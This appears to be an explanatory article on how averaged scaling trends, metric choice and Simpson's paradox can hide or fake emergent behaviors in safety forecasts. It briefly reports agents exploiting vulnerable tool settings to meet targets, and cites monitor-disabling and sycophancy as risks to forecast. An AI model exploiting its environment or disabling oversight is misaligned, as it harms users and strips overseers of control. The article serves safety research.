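# Why aggregate scaling trends can mislead safety forecasts about emergent behaviors

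## Scaling trends and what safety forecasts ask of them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. These models improve in a fairly regular way as developers make them bigger and train them longer. A *scaling trend* is the change in a measured quantity, such as an error rate or a test score, as model size, data, computing power or another measure of scale grows. Developers fit a curve to the trend among small, cheap models and use it to predict how a large, expensive one will perform. Safety planners also extend such curves to estimate which dangers a future model will bring and when.

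Most of these curves show an *aggregate trend*, which is a scaling trend in an average or a sum. Averages extrapolate well because they are steadier than their parts. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this to how seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Safety forecasts are usually about specific behaviors, which are more like the weather on a particular day. This matters in practice because some developers want to use an average to guide decisions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed one such average, the pretraining loss, as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

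### Scale, loss and the power law

Scale has three main components. The first is the number of parameters (N), the adjustable numbers inside the network. The second is data (D), the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. The third is compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOPs. For a standard network, C is roughly 6ND, so training Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

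Developers train a model in several *training phases*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Later phases, such as preference training and reinforcement learning, teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its penalty on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. The loss is the mean penalty over a very large number of tokens. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information.

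Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For model size, with ample data, the usual form today is

L(N) = E + A/N^a

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the excess loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the exponent a sets how fast that excess shrinks as the model grows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) added a similar term for data, B/D^b, and fitted the whole formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data and found that the fit was wrong because the fitting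 procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478.

With those numbers, and enough data to ignore the data term, the formula gives:

| Parameters (N) | Excess loss (A/N^a) | log10 of excess | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.796 | −0.10 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.357 | −0.45 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | −0.79 | 1.98 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | −1.14 | 1.89 |

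Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the excess loss by 10^−0.3478, or about 0.45, so the excess is a straight line with slope −0.3478 on log-log axes. Suppose a developer has trained only the two smaller models and knows the floor. The line through those two points drops by 0.348 for each tenfold increase in size. Two more increases take the base-10 logarithm of the excess from −0.45 to −1.14, so the developer predicts a loss of 1.89 for a model a hundred times larger than either one the developer has trained.

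Few quantities in machine learning are as predictable as loss. The standard error on the exponent is 0.02, which over two tenfold steps changes the excess loss by about 10 percent, or less than 0.01 in the loss. The floor is a weaker point because its standard error, 0.03, is a large fraction of the 0.072 excess that remains at 100 billion parameters. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that an exponent describes one model family over the interval that researchers fitted, and that a change in data or training method can alter both slope and floor. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in their own results, so projections from very small models disagreed with projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to low-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute,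 and the errors grew with the gap in compute.

### Loss and performance on a task

Users of a language model want correct answers, and safety researchers want to know whether it will deceive a user or help with a weapon. Loss doesn't measure either of these directly. It tends to correlate with them on average, but the correlation can be weak for any one task.

Arithmetic is the clearest early case. Ganguli and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 models got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time below 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion, and 80 percent at 175 billion. The loss showed no comparable jump. The same researchers point out that any specific task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to a sum, and that the model's probability for the right digit rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens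 falls by about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045. In the table above, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.088, more than a thousand times as much.

Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what can be learned about large models from small ones, reports that models with equal loss then have similar capabilities, even across different sizes and architectures. But the relationship between loss and capability differs greatly from task to task, and capability does not always improve as loss falls. In machine translation, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), loss can keep falling while translation quality gets worse.

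Pretraining loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that reinforcement learning does not affect it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

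Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the sudden cases their usual name. Their definition of an emergent ability has two parts:

- **Absence at small scale.** Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
- **Failure of extrapolation.** Extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted it.

On a graph, performance stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without a major change in design. A forecast that extended the flat part of the curve would have missed this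 improvement.

An ability's absence from smaller models and the failure of extrapolation to predict it need not go together. The absence is a fact about the models, but extrapolation can fail because the forecaster plotted the wrong quantity, and part of the dispute over whether emergence is real concerns this difference. Wei and colleagues found that on six such tasks the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance, although this did not let them predict at what scale the scores would rise. They also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can lower it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to this use of the word "emergence", which they would reserve for cases where a network forms new and more compact internal representations. For safety, a slightly broader notion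 than ability is useful. An *emergent behavior* is one, wanted or not, that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict.

Trends can also bend or run the wrong way:

- *Inverse scaling* is performance that gets worse as scale grows.
- *U-shaped scaling* is performance that first worsens and then improves.
- *Inverted-U scaling* is performance that first improves and then worsens.

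In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei treats one U-shaped case as a particularly good example of emergence because performance fell over several model sizes before rising sharply. A forecast based only on the smaller models would have been wrong about both the direction and the amount of change.

### What a scaling study averages

By the time a scaling trend reaches a graph, researchers have usually averaged over several things at once.

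| Averaged over | A typical number | What may differ inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Pretraining loss | Common words and the digits of a sum |
| Questions | Accuracy on a benchmark | Easy questions and hard ones |
| Tasks | One score for a set of tests | History, law and mathematics |
| Prompts | Mean rate of harmful answers | Wordings that the model refuses and wordings that it obeys |
| Training runs | Mean over repeated runs | Runs that learned a skill and runs that did not |
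| Training phases | Score of the finished model | Gains in pretraining and losses in preference training |
| Model families | One curve across developers | Families that become safer with size and families that do not |
| Risks | An overall safety score | Flattery, false answers and hidden triggers |

Every average also depends on weights, which are often a by-product of some other decision. In the training mix for Chinchilla, web pages made up 45 percent and code from GitHub 4 percent, so an improvement on web pages counted about eleven times as much toward the loss as an equal improvement on code. OpenAI's recently published loss figures are instead averaged over a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase, so two curves that are both labeled "loss" can measure performance on different kinds of text.

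The last two rows of the table matter most directly for safety, and there is evidence for both. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether AI agents break rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. It compared smaller and larger models in two families, and the larger model was safer in one family but less safe in the other. Some of the larger models' failures came from examining the environment more closely. They read their tools' source code and found and exploited vulnerable settings, while the smaller model simply ran the tool. Two families are too few to show which pattern is typical, but a single curve through both would be hard to interpret.

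*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated separate trends for different risks in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers scaled as N^−0.05, where N is the number of parameters, and the compute needed to correct risky dispositions scaled as N^0.48. Over that range of sizes, the fitted exponents imply a fall of about a fifth for false answers and an elevenfold rise for risky dispositions, though model size grew faster still. The trend for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was undetermined. The trend in a combined safety score would depend on how much weight its designer gave to each risk.

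### The questions a safety forecast must answer

A useful safety forecast starts from a specific behavior, such as a model disabling a monitor that would interrupt its task. Planners need to know whether the behavior will appear, at what scale or date, how often, and with how much warning. A developer could predict its next model's loss exactly and still not know any of this.

Loss is an average, and the formula for it has no term for the particular behavior a safety forecast is about. Models with the same loss can differ in that behavior if their data or later training differ. Forecasters must also identify the behavior before they can predict it. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) separates predicting which abilities a model of a given size will develop from predicting the full set of abilities that such models could ever develop. A forecaster may do well at the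 first task and still miss a danger that nobody thought to list. When researchers can name a failure, they can at least pose questions about it directly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does this with more than 5,000 questions about 16 failure modes, and its test set holds out the five most capable models, so forecasters must predict the behavior of strong models from weaker ones.

To predict the scale at which a behavior will appear, a forecaster has to know the loss at which it begins. There is no data from which to estimate that loss until one model has shown the behavior, after which the estimate may carry over to other models with the same training data. Predicting a date also requires forecasting how fast developers will increase scale, and that forecast can be wrong even when the relation between loss and scale holds. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration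 in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster using the earlier slope would have expected one year of the recent progress to take about seven years.

The frequency of a behavior is hard to infer from an average. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1 percent of test conversations. Every prompt might carry a 1 percent risk, or one prompt in a hundred might produce the harmful answer every time. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, anyone who finds the right prompt can get the harmful answer whenever they like. The overall rate can also change if real users send a different mix of prompts from the test set.

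Safety forecasts also need to give warning. *Lead time* is how long before an event a forecast of it is issued. It means little without a count of false alarms, because a forecaster who always predicts the event will never miss it or predict it late. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) therefore scores its forecasts on lead time at a capped rate of false alarms. How closely a curve fits past averages measures neither lead time nor false alarms. In the GPT-3 family, the last sign before reliable three-digit addition was a score of 8 percent at 13 billion parameters, and the next larger model scored 80 percent. According to Wei, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviors are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

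## How averages hide or reverse trends: the statistics

A model's average failure rate across a set of tasks can change because the model gets better or worse at particular kinds of task, or because the mix of tasks shifts. These effects can work in opposite directions, so the average can rise even while the model becomes more reliable at every kind of task.

### Change within groups and change in the mix

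Let x be a measure of scale, such as the logarithm of compute, and sort the tasks into groups. At scale x, group g makes up a share w_g of all tasks and has a failure rate f_g. The shares add up to 1. The pooled failure rate is

F = Σ w_g f_g

Both the shares and the failure rates can depend on x, so by the product rule

dF/dx = Σ w_g f_g′ + Σ w_g′ f_g

where a prime marks a derivative with respect to x. The sum containing f_g′ is the change within groups, averaged over the current mix. The sum containing w_g′ is the *composition effect*, the part of the change that comes from the mix. With two groups, the composition effect is the growth in one group's share times the gap between the two failure rates. It is zero if the mix stays constant or if both groups fail equally often.

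Suppose a small model does mostly short tasks, and a large model does many more long ones:

| | Small model: share of tasks | Small model: failure rate | Large model: share of tasks | Large model: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90% | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| Long tasks | 10% | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| All tasks | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 9.4% |

The large model fails less often than the small one on both short and long tasks, but its pooled failure rate is more than twice as high. This is because both models fail more often on long tasks, and long tasks make up six times as large a share of the large model's work.

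When the difference between two models' averages is split into a change within groups and a composition effect, the size of each part depends on which model's mix of groups is used as weights. With the small model's mix, the change within groups is −1.4 percentage points and the composition effect is +7.0. With the large model's mix, they are −3.4 and +9.0. Both pairs add up to +5.6, so readers can't tell from the total which mix was used, and anyone who publishes such a split should state it.

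The same numbers in the opposite order can lead to a more dangerous mistake. Suppose the older model spends 60 percent of its time on long tasks, and the developer then restricts its successor mostly to short ones. The successor fails more often on both short tasks (2 percent instead of 1) and long tasks (20 percent instead of 15), but the pooled rate falls from 9.4 to 3.8 percent. A planner who watched only the pooled rate would think the new model was safer until users gave it long tasks again.

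Testing every model on the same questions removes the composition effect and leaves only Σ w_g f_g′, the sum of each group's trend weighted by its share. If the failure rate falls in every group, this sum must be negative, since no share is negative. So an average with fixed weights can't reverse a trend that all the groups share.

An average can cancel out opposing trends. If the failure rate rises by 10 points on half of the questions and falls by 10 points on the other half, the average doesn't change. When the groups are unequal, the larger group's trend can hide the smaller group's. If the failure rate falls by 1 point on 90 percent of the questions and rises by 5 points on the rest, the average falls by 0.4 points, and a graph of the average doesn't show the increase.

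### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

When combining groups reverses a trend found within each of them, statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84 percent of men and 78 percent of women got in. But one faculty admitted 97 percent of women and 91 percent of men, and the other admitted 33 percent of women and 20 percent of men. Women did worse overall because 30 percent of them applied to the more selective faculty, compared with 10 percent of men. This is a composition effect in which the applicant's sex plays the role that model scale plays in a scaling trend.

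In a simulation that Kievit and colleagues cite, 1.67 percent of random tables with two groups, two treatments and two outcomes showed a full reversal. That figure is of little use for estimating how common reversals are in AI evaluations, where the mix of tasks doesn't vary at random. Users tend to give stronger models harder work, which is the kind of shift that produces reversals.

People are also bad at spotting the paradox. In one set of experiments, participants learned that one of two graduate schools was much more selective and that more women applied to it. They could state these facts correctly and knew that women did better within each school, but they still concluded from the overall figures that the university discriminated against women.

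A related mistake is the *ecological fallacy*, which is to assume that a relationship between group averages also holds within the groups. The sociologist William Robinson described it in 1950. Suppose developer A has models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters that fail 10, 11 and 12 percent of the time, and developer B has models with 50, 100 and 200 billion parameters that fail 4, 5 and 6 percent of the time. A line through all six points slopes down, perhaps because developer B spends more on safety. But each developer's larger models fail more often than its smaller ones, so anyone who used the line to forecast what happens when either developer scales up would get the direction wrong.

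Psychologists run into this problem when they compare people. People who are faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying.

According to Kievit and colleagues, the cases of Simpson's paradox have no single mathematical property in common, so no one test can catch them all. They describe several warning signs:

- A claim crosses levels, for example from a population to its subgroups or from differences between people to changes within one person.
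- The groups have different baseline rates and also different shares of the cases.
- The points scatter more widely around the trend line at one end than at the other.
- The points form clusters, which may be separate populations with separate trends.

These signs can mislead. Two opposite trends can cancel so that the scatter looks even along the line. Software for finding clusters also tends to find more of them as the sample grows, whether or not they matter. Kievit and colleagues recommend plotting the data, checking whether the overall pattern holds within each group, and, where possible, intervening on individuals instead of comparing them. The closest equivalent for scaling trends is to train one family of models at several sizes with the same method and give every model the same tasks.

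### Choosing between the pooled and the split figure

Is the large model in the table above safer or more dangerous than the small one? The answer depends on why the mix changed.

Suppose the evaluators tested the large model a year later, after replacing most of their short tasks with long ones. The model did not cause this change in mix, so task length is a *confounder*, a third factor that distorts the comparison, and the evaluators should hold it constant. On the small model's mix of tasks, the large model would fail 2.4 percent of the time and the small one 3.8 percent.

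Now suppose that users gave the large model long tasks because it could finish them. Task length is then a *mediator*, a step on the path by which scale affects failures. A planner estimating how many failures to expect should use the pooled figure. Failures per million tasks rise from 38,000 to 94,000, even though the model has improved at each kind of task.

The table is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them. Kievit and colleagues take this point from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that observational data alone can't establish whether a third variable is a confounder or a mediator. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the models came to do the tasks they did. Forecasters also need to predict the failure rates and the mix of tasks separately, because the mix depends on customers and prices as well as on what the model can do.

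### Crossover and removable interactions

When scale affects two groups differently, statisticians call this an *interaction* between scale and group. Whether there is an interaction can depend on the units. Suppose a larger model raises accuracy from 50 to 90 percent on easy questions and from 1 to 8.3 percent on hard ones. The gain in percentage points is larger on the easy questions (40 against 7.3), but accuracy grows by a larger factor on the hard ones (8.3 against 1.8). The odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, rise ninefold in both groups, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured in odds.

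Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained which interactions survive a change of units. He considered rescalings that preserve order, so that a higher score stays higher, but may stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. There are two cases for a table with two groups and two model sizes:

- In a *removable interaction*, scale moves both groups in the same direction and the same group stays ahead. Some rescaling will make the two changes equal, and the interaction disappears.
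- In a *crossover interaction*, scale raises one group and lowers the other, or the group that was behind moves ahead. No rescaling can remove this, because a rise stays a rise and a fall stays a fall.

A crossover can be hard to see on a graph, depending on which variable is on the horizontal axis, so researchers should draw the graph both ways. Suppose a small model gets 50 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones right, while a large model gets 90 and 10 percent. With model size on the horizontal axis, the lines for easy and hard questions never touch. With difficulty on the horizontal axis, the lines for the small and large models cross.

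Few researchers seem to know about this result. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) describe showing hypothetical experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty. Only four recognized the removable interaction. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the problem. Of 66 significant interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four clearly or apparently crossed over. The survey didn't include AI researchers, but they also tend to report percentages. Percentages are a bounded scale, and *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a later paper on the problem, lists bounded scales among the situations where it arises.

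A removable interaction, one that disappears when the measure is rescaled, can still matter. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept it as a fact about the measured quantity, and object only to treating it as a fact about a hidden process that the measurement reflects imperfectly. If dangerous failures rise from 1 to 2 percent in one setting and from 10 to 30 percent in another, the second setting needs more attention, because the harm depends on how many failures occur. But we can't conclude from these numbers that scale worsens the model's underlying disposition faster in the second setting. The debate over whether a metric can create a sudden jump in ability is also about rescaling.

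Loftus noted an exception for larger tables. With at least three levels of both factors, some interactions resist every rescaling even though nothing crosses. Here is one of his numerical examples, relabeled as accuracy by model size and difficulty:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Mid-sized model | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Large model | 50% | 70% | 90% |

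Larger models do better at every level of difficulty, and every model does better on easier questions. Suppose some rescaling removed the interaction, so that each score became a size effect plus an ease effect. The large model on medium questions (70) beats the mid-sized model on easy ones (65), so

large + medium > mid-sized + easy

The mid-sized model on hard questions (45) beats the small model on medium ones (35), so

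mid-sized + hard > small + medium

Adding these inequalities and canceling the terms that appear on both sides gives large + hard > small + easy. But the large model scores 50 on hard questions and the small model scores 55 on easy ones, so no such rescaling exists.

Averaging creates a further problem. Loftus's result concerns the rescaling of finished scores. Researchers often rescale each item first and then take the average, which can reverse the direction of a trend. Suppose a model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a larger model gives them 0.9 and 0.2:

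| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Larger model, probability | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Smaller model, log-probability | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Larger model, log-probability | −0.11 | −1.61 | −0.86 |

The larger model looks better by mean probability, which rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but worse by mean log-probability, which falls. The logarithm preserves the order of the two models on each question, but the drop to 0.2 lowers the mean log-probability more than the rise to 0.9 raises it. Taking the logarithm after averaging would have kept the larger model ahead, since ln 0.50 is −0.69 and ln 0.55 is −0.60.

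This kind of reversal can occur only if the larger model does better on some questions and worse on others. If it did better on every question, its average would be higher under any order-preserving rescaling. A different choice of metric for each question might remove a crossover between two group averages, so such a crossover is weaker evidence than one between two individual questions.

### Testing for a crossover

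Measured trends are noisy, so one group can appear to get worse by chance. Gail and Simon published the most widely used test for this in 1985, for clinical trials in which a treatment might help some patients and harm others. It needs groups that don't overlap, and estimates that are roughly normally distributed with reliable standard errors. It has four steps:

1. Divide the estimated effect in each group by its standard error, which gives a value z for the group.
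2. Square the z values. Add up the squares for the groups with positive effects, and do the same separately for the groups with negative effects.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums and call it Q. If all the effects have the same sign, Q is 0 and there is no evidence of a crossover.
4. Convert Q into a p-value. For G groups, this is Σ b(k) P(χ²_k > Q), with k running from 1 to G − 1. Here b(k) is the probability of k heads in G − 1 fair coin tosses, and χ²_k is a chi-squared variable, the sum of k squared standard normal variables.

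Held's short program for the Gail–Simon test, *R/gailSimon.R*, includes an example that tests whether an effect changes direction across four groups. The effects are 0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151, and dividing them by their standard errors gives z values of 2.07, −1.65, −0.77 and −2.76. The squared z values total 4.28 for the positive group and 10.94 for the three negative groups, and the test statistic Q is the smaller total, 4.28. The corresponding chi-squared probabilities are 0.039, 0.118 and 0.233. Weighting them by 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and adding the results gives a p-value of 0.088, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05 even though the positive effect would be significant on its own.

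With two groups, the formula reduces to half the probability that χ²_1 exceeds Q. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) explains that the test then detects a crossover only if the two effects have opposite signs and both are statistically significant. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) discusses a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery, in which good outcomes rose from 57 to 69 percent among men and fell from 66 to 64 percent among women. A standard test for interaction between treatment and sex was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test for a crossover was not (p > 0.2).

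Bayman and colleagues also estimated the probability of a crossover directly. Their prior probability was 16 percent, and the data raised it to 64 percent. When they counted only effects of about 10 percentage points or more in each direction, the probability was practically zero. A safety team could use the same approach, deciding in advance how large a deterioration would matter.

The test is especially weak when there are many groups and only a few go the wrong way. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, simulated 100 groups with a true crossover in six different patterns. They compared the Gail–Simon test with a method of their own, and these are the shares of simulations in which each detected the crossover:

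| True pattern among 100 groups | Gail–Simon | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 strong positive, 1 strong negative, 98 zero | 13% | 6% |
| 1 strong positive, 99 weak negative | 0% | 85% |
| 20 weak positive, 80 weak negative | 3% | 52% |
| 50 weak positive, 50 weak negative | 94% | 98% |
| Effects spread evenly from −1.5 to 2 | 68% | 88% |
| Effects spread evenly from −1.5 to 4 | 8% | 74% |

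With 100 groups, Q must exceed about 69 to reach a p-value of 0.05. A single group with a z of 4 adds only 16, although it would be very strong evidence on its own. This is why the test did worst when a model improved almost everywhere and got much worse in one place, which is the case that should worry a safety team most.

Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this by testing each direction separately. To look for positive effects, they discard the groups with clearly negative ones, correct for that selection, and combine the evidence from the rest. Their method is weak at detecting crossovers in which one group has a positive effect, one has a negative effect, and the rest have none. It found only 6 percent of these, while a simple correction for the number of groups found 60 percent.

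A significant result also doesn't show which groups get worse. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) gives a method for setting lower limits on the numbers of groups with positive and negative effects. Its guarantee holds even if the researcher picks the groups after seeing the data. Without such a correction, anyone who splits the data in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to get worse.

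Emergent behaviors raise a harder statistical problem, because the claim is usually that scale has an effect in one range of model sizes and none in another. Hudson and Shojaie show that the usual test can never confirm this, since no finite amount of noisy data can establish that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing whether one effect is larger than the other by at least a chosen factor. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that small differences are very hard to detect when scores are near chance. A flat trend among small models may therefore hide slow progress.

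### Fairness training that helped on average

A study of bias in language models shows how an average can hide harm. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to avoid gender bias and then checked whether the models' answers about other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance, had changed. The study compares models before and after training rather than models of different sizes, but the same statistics apply.

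The test questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is an option such as "unknown". The other half supply the missing information, so the right answer is a particular person or group.

Pooled over both halves, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The split results for physical appearance were very different:

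| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

After the training, all three models were more likely to pick a person when the text gave no basis for choosing one. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these wrong answers followed a stereotype. But each one is an unsupported judgment about someone, and the pooled figure didn't show that they had become more common.

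Paraschou and colleagues connect the result to Simpson's paradox, but strictly speaking it is cancellation, because accuracy fell on one half of the questions and rose by more on the other. It is also a crossover interaction, so no rescaling of the accuracies could remove the interaction. For Mistral and Llama, the reported significance levels (p < 0.001 for each half) imply a Gail–Simon p-value below 0.0005, if the two halves count as independent samples. The Gail–Simon test works well here because there are only two groups and both effects are large.

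The evidence is weaker elsewhere in the study. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability status fell significantly only in Llama. One of the p-values for Qwen is 1.611, which is impossible, so that model's significance levels need checking. Before the training, Mistral often failed to give a valid answer, and the published accuracies exclude those failures. Counting them as wrong would shrink Mistral's decline on ambiguous questions from 11.0 to about 7.6 points.

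The pooled gains also depend on the benchmark's even split between the two kinds of question. For Llama, pooled accuracy on physical appearance would have fallen if more than about 59 percent of the questions had been ambiguous.

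## How the choice of metric creates or removes a jump

The choice of how to score a model's answers can alone produce a jump in a graph of its performance. A *threshold metric* gives credit only when an answer passes a cutoff. The most common one is exact match, which is 1 if every token of the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A *continuous metric*, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, registers small changes.

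Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps come from threshold metrics, and that the same models improve smoothly under other metrics. If so, planners might have less to fear from sudden new dangers. Schaeffer drew that conclusion in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article by Stanford's AI institute, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

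### From smooth progress to an abrupt curve

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as ℓ = (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants.
2. The probability that the model gets one token right is then p = e^−ℓ, which rises smoothly toward 1.
3. If an answer has L tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.
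4. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token (p) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model that gets half of the tokens right almost never gets a whole ten-token answer right. At that level, one more percentage point of accuracy per token adds only 0.02 points to exact match. At 95 percent accuracy per token, it adds more than 6 points. A plot of exact match alone therefore shows a flat line near zero and then a steep climb, even if accuracy per token rose steadily.

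With longer answers, exact-match accuracy also rises only at larger model sizes. Exact match equals e^(−Lℓ) for an answer of L tokens with a loss of ℓ per token, so a model needs a tenth of the loss per token to do as well on ten tokens as on one. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) expresses this as a required increase in scale by a factor of L^(1/a), where a is the exponent of the power law by which loss falls with scale. With an exponent of 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla value, a model has to be about 720 times larger to do as well on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer.

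Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent and treat p^L as an approximation. If a model's errors cluster in the same answers, exact match will be higher than p^L. If the model gets either all the tokens in an answer right or all of them wrong, exact match equals p and there is no distortion. The formula may also explain only part of a jump. If we treat each answer in GPT-3's three-digit addition as three independent digits, the rise from 8 to 80 percent implies that accuracy per digit rose from 43 to 93 percent. That rise is gentler, but most people would still call it large.

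Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single letter. Take a test with two options per question. A model that gives the right option a probability of 48 percent on every question scores 0, and one that gives it 52 percent scores 100. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a model doesn't pass 50 percent on all of them at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes accuracy more generally as the probability that a hidden, continuous score exceeds a cutoff. The less that score varies between questions, the more steeply accuracy climbs.

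Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. The lowest nonzero score on a test with n questions is 1/n. If a model's true exact-match rate is 0.001, it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. It takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic, the source of some of the best-known jumps. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. On this measure the models improved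 smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not convinced. Their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, points out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the graphs with extra test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and the answer 2724 is only one edit away but off by 7,000. In addition, the largest of the four models is 26 times the size of the next one, so the data provide little evidence about how performance changes between those sizes.

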